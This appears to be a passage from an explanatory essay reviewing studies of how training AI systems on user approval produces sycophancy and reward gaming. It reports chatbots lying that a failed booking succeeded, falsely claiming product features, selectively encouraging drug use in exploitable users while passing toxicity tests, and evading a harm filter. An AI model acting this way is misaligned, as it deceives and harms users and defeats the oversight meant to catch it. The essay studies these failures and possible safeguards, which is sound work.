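Two studies from late 2026 suggest that human ratings are only part of the reason chatbots flatter people. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. On average, the models were about as sycophantic before they learned from comparisons between good and bad answers as afterwards. That stage increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But the developers of those models didn't train them on a stream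 of approval from live users, which was part of OpenAI's training.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for flattery in human judgments. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser 28% of the time and less agreeable 20% of the time. Much of this preference was reasonable because the user was right. However, when users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the gap grew from about 9 percentage points to 23. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study people's values, the gap on such claims was slightly negative (−2). Whether people reward flattery therefore seems to depend on who is judging and what they think they are judging.

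Personalisation had the largest effect in that study. Putting a matching profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. Adapting a robot to one owner's face would also be a form of personalisation.

### Chatbots that learned to say goodbye

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a reward for pleasing reactions on real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a message, and do so for about one in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and added its predictions to the rewards for helpfulness and safety, using a different weight for each of three chatbots. Each chatbot then answered at least a million messages.

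| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and to people who hadn't finished. This is a credit assignment error, because the farewell got the reward meant for the whole conversation. A robot vacuum that learns from smiles could make the same kind of error.

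Han and colleagues found that giving hearts a small weight limited the problem, and they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. The messages also became bubblier, which may be a problem in itself. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by about 11 when the user stated a belief.

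### Learning to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that the same kind of training can produce much worse behaviour than saying goodbye too often to earn hearts. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

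In one setting, a user asked a chatbot for help booking a ticket, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to hide the failure by saying that the booking had succeeded.

In another experiment, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This behavior would barely show in averages over all users, and the trained model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't get worse.

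The attempted remedies were disappointing. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training examples, improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

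The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers wrote instructions that made some of these simulated users easy to exploit. The results are therefore strong evidence about how training on exploitable feedback affects a model, but not about how many real people give such feedback. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards.

Evidence from real users is similar but less dramatic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. The most common kind of severe case, which risked giving people false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Some people sent messages Claude had written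 for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and people might like these conversations for other reasons, such as getting sympathy in a crisis. Even so, an agent trained on these ratings would have some incentive to produce more such conversations.

### Waiting for the outcome

One solution to people approving too early is to ask them later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot that knew the features of three products when the customer didn't. The study scored each outcome by its true value to the customer: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature, and up to 1, depending on the price, for buying a suitable product.

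When the chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose, but the true value of their purchases fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot learned, for example, to say that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. In the other version, a language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the customer gave a rating only after seeing the result. Satisfaction and true value both rose. Most of the customers were simulated too, but a study with human participants also found that this version improved both satisfaction and true value.

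This safeguard is harder to use with faces. An owner can look under the rug before pressing a button, but most facial reactions come within seconds of whatever caused them. If the owner frowns on finding the dirt a week later, the vacuum has to work out which of the week's actions caused the frown. Designers could get some of the same benefit by making the vacuum report its failures before it interprets the owner's face. A smile after "there is still dirt under the rug" is much better evidence that the owner approves of the actual result than a smile at a hall that only looks clean.

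### When people know the agent is adapting

People who know that an agent adapts to their faces can mislead it by faking their reactions, which is one of three risks that Cui and colleagues identify. For example, someone could scowl whenever the hospital robot approached their door, and the robot might then block someone else's door instead.

Faking or hiding annoyance changes how often people frown, so an agent with out-of-date frown rates will draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose owners who care about the rug start hiding their annoyance and frown at only 10% of tangles, the same rate as owners who don't care. A blank face then contains no information about whether the owner cares. A vacuum still using the old rate of 60% would lower the probability that the owner cares to 31% and, as in the earlier example, drive across the rug next time. If instead owners who don't care start frowning at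 60% of tangles, the same rate as owners who care, a frown is equally uninformative, but the vacuum would still raise the probability to 86%.

People change their expressions when they think an agent is learning from them, as the visitors to the Amsterdam science museum did. Those visitors were trying to help the agent, and there is much less evidence about people who try to fool an agent or hide their feelings from it. Occasional button presses could help detect changes in how often someone frowns, but not if that person also presses the button strategically.

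People may also withdraw when they notice that an agent is trying to please them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who stopped having conversations with a chatbot they found manipulative and used it only for practical tasks. If people who dislike flattery leave, more of the remaining feedback will come from those who enjoy it.

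Cui and colleagues also raise the risk that a mapping trained on biased data will work badly for people who are poorly represented among the faces it learned from. They propose training it on the particular user as a safeguard. The results from the neck-mounted camera partly support this, but that study didn't test whether personal training closes gaps between groups. Cui and colleagues also warn against treating a mapping's output as a description of someone's character.

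The researchers' remaining concern is that companies could record people's reactions without consent, for example to advertisements or political messages, and use them to infer sensitive beliefs or make the messages more persuasive. The company's goal here is the reaction itself, so interpreting reactions more accurately makes the problem worse. Cui and colleagues propose no technical way to stop a company that doesn't ask for consent, though privacy law may deter some companies.

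### Buttons can be gamed too

Most of the failures above involved buttons, so switching from faces to deliberate feedback doesn't remove the problem. It's also easier to give dishonest feedback with a button than with a face, because pressing "bad" doesn't require faking an expression.

People who press a button at least know they are giving feedback. The owner can laugh at the spinning vacuum and then press "bad", or wait to see whether the fringe is damaged before pressing anything. If the vacuum starts to spin more often, an owner who has been pressing "good" has some idea why, while one whose laughter trained it may think it is broken.

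An agent that watches faces can also tailor its behaviour to the person more easily. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are usually harder to exploit than users, because the model generally has no information about the rater and can only learn tricks that work on people in general. A camera pointed at the owner's face provides much more information than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a chatbot collects. The vacuum could try something, check the owner's expression a second or two later, and try something else, without the owner knowing that it was learning from them.
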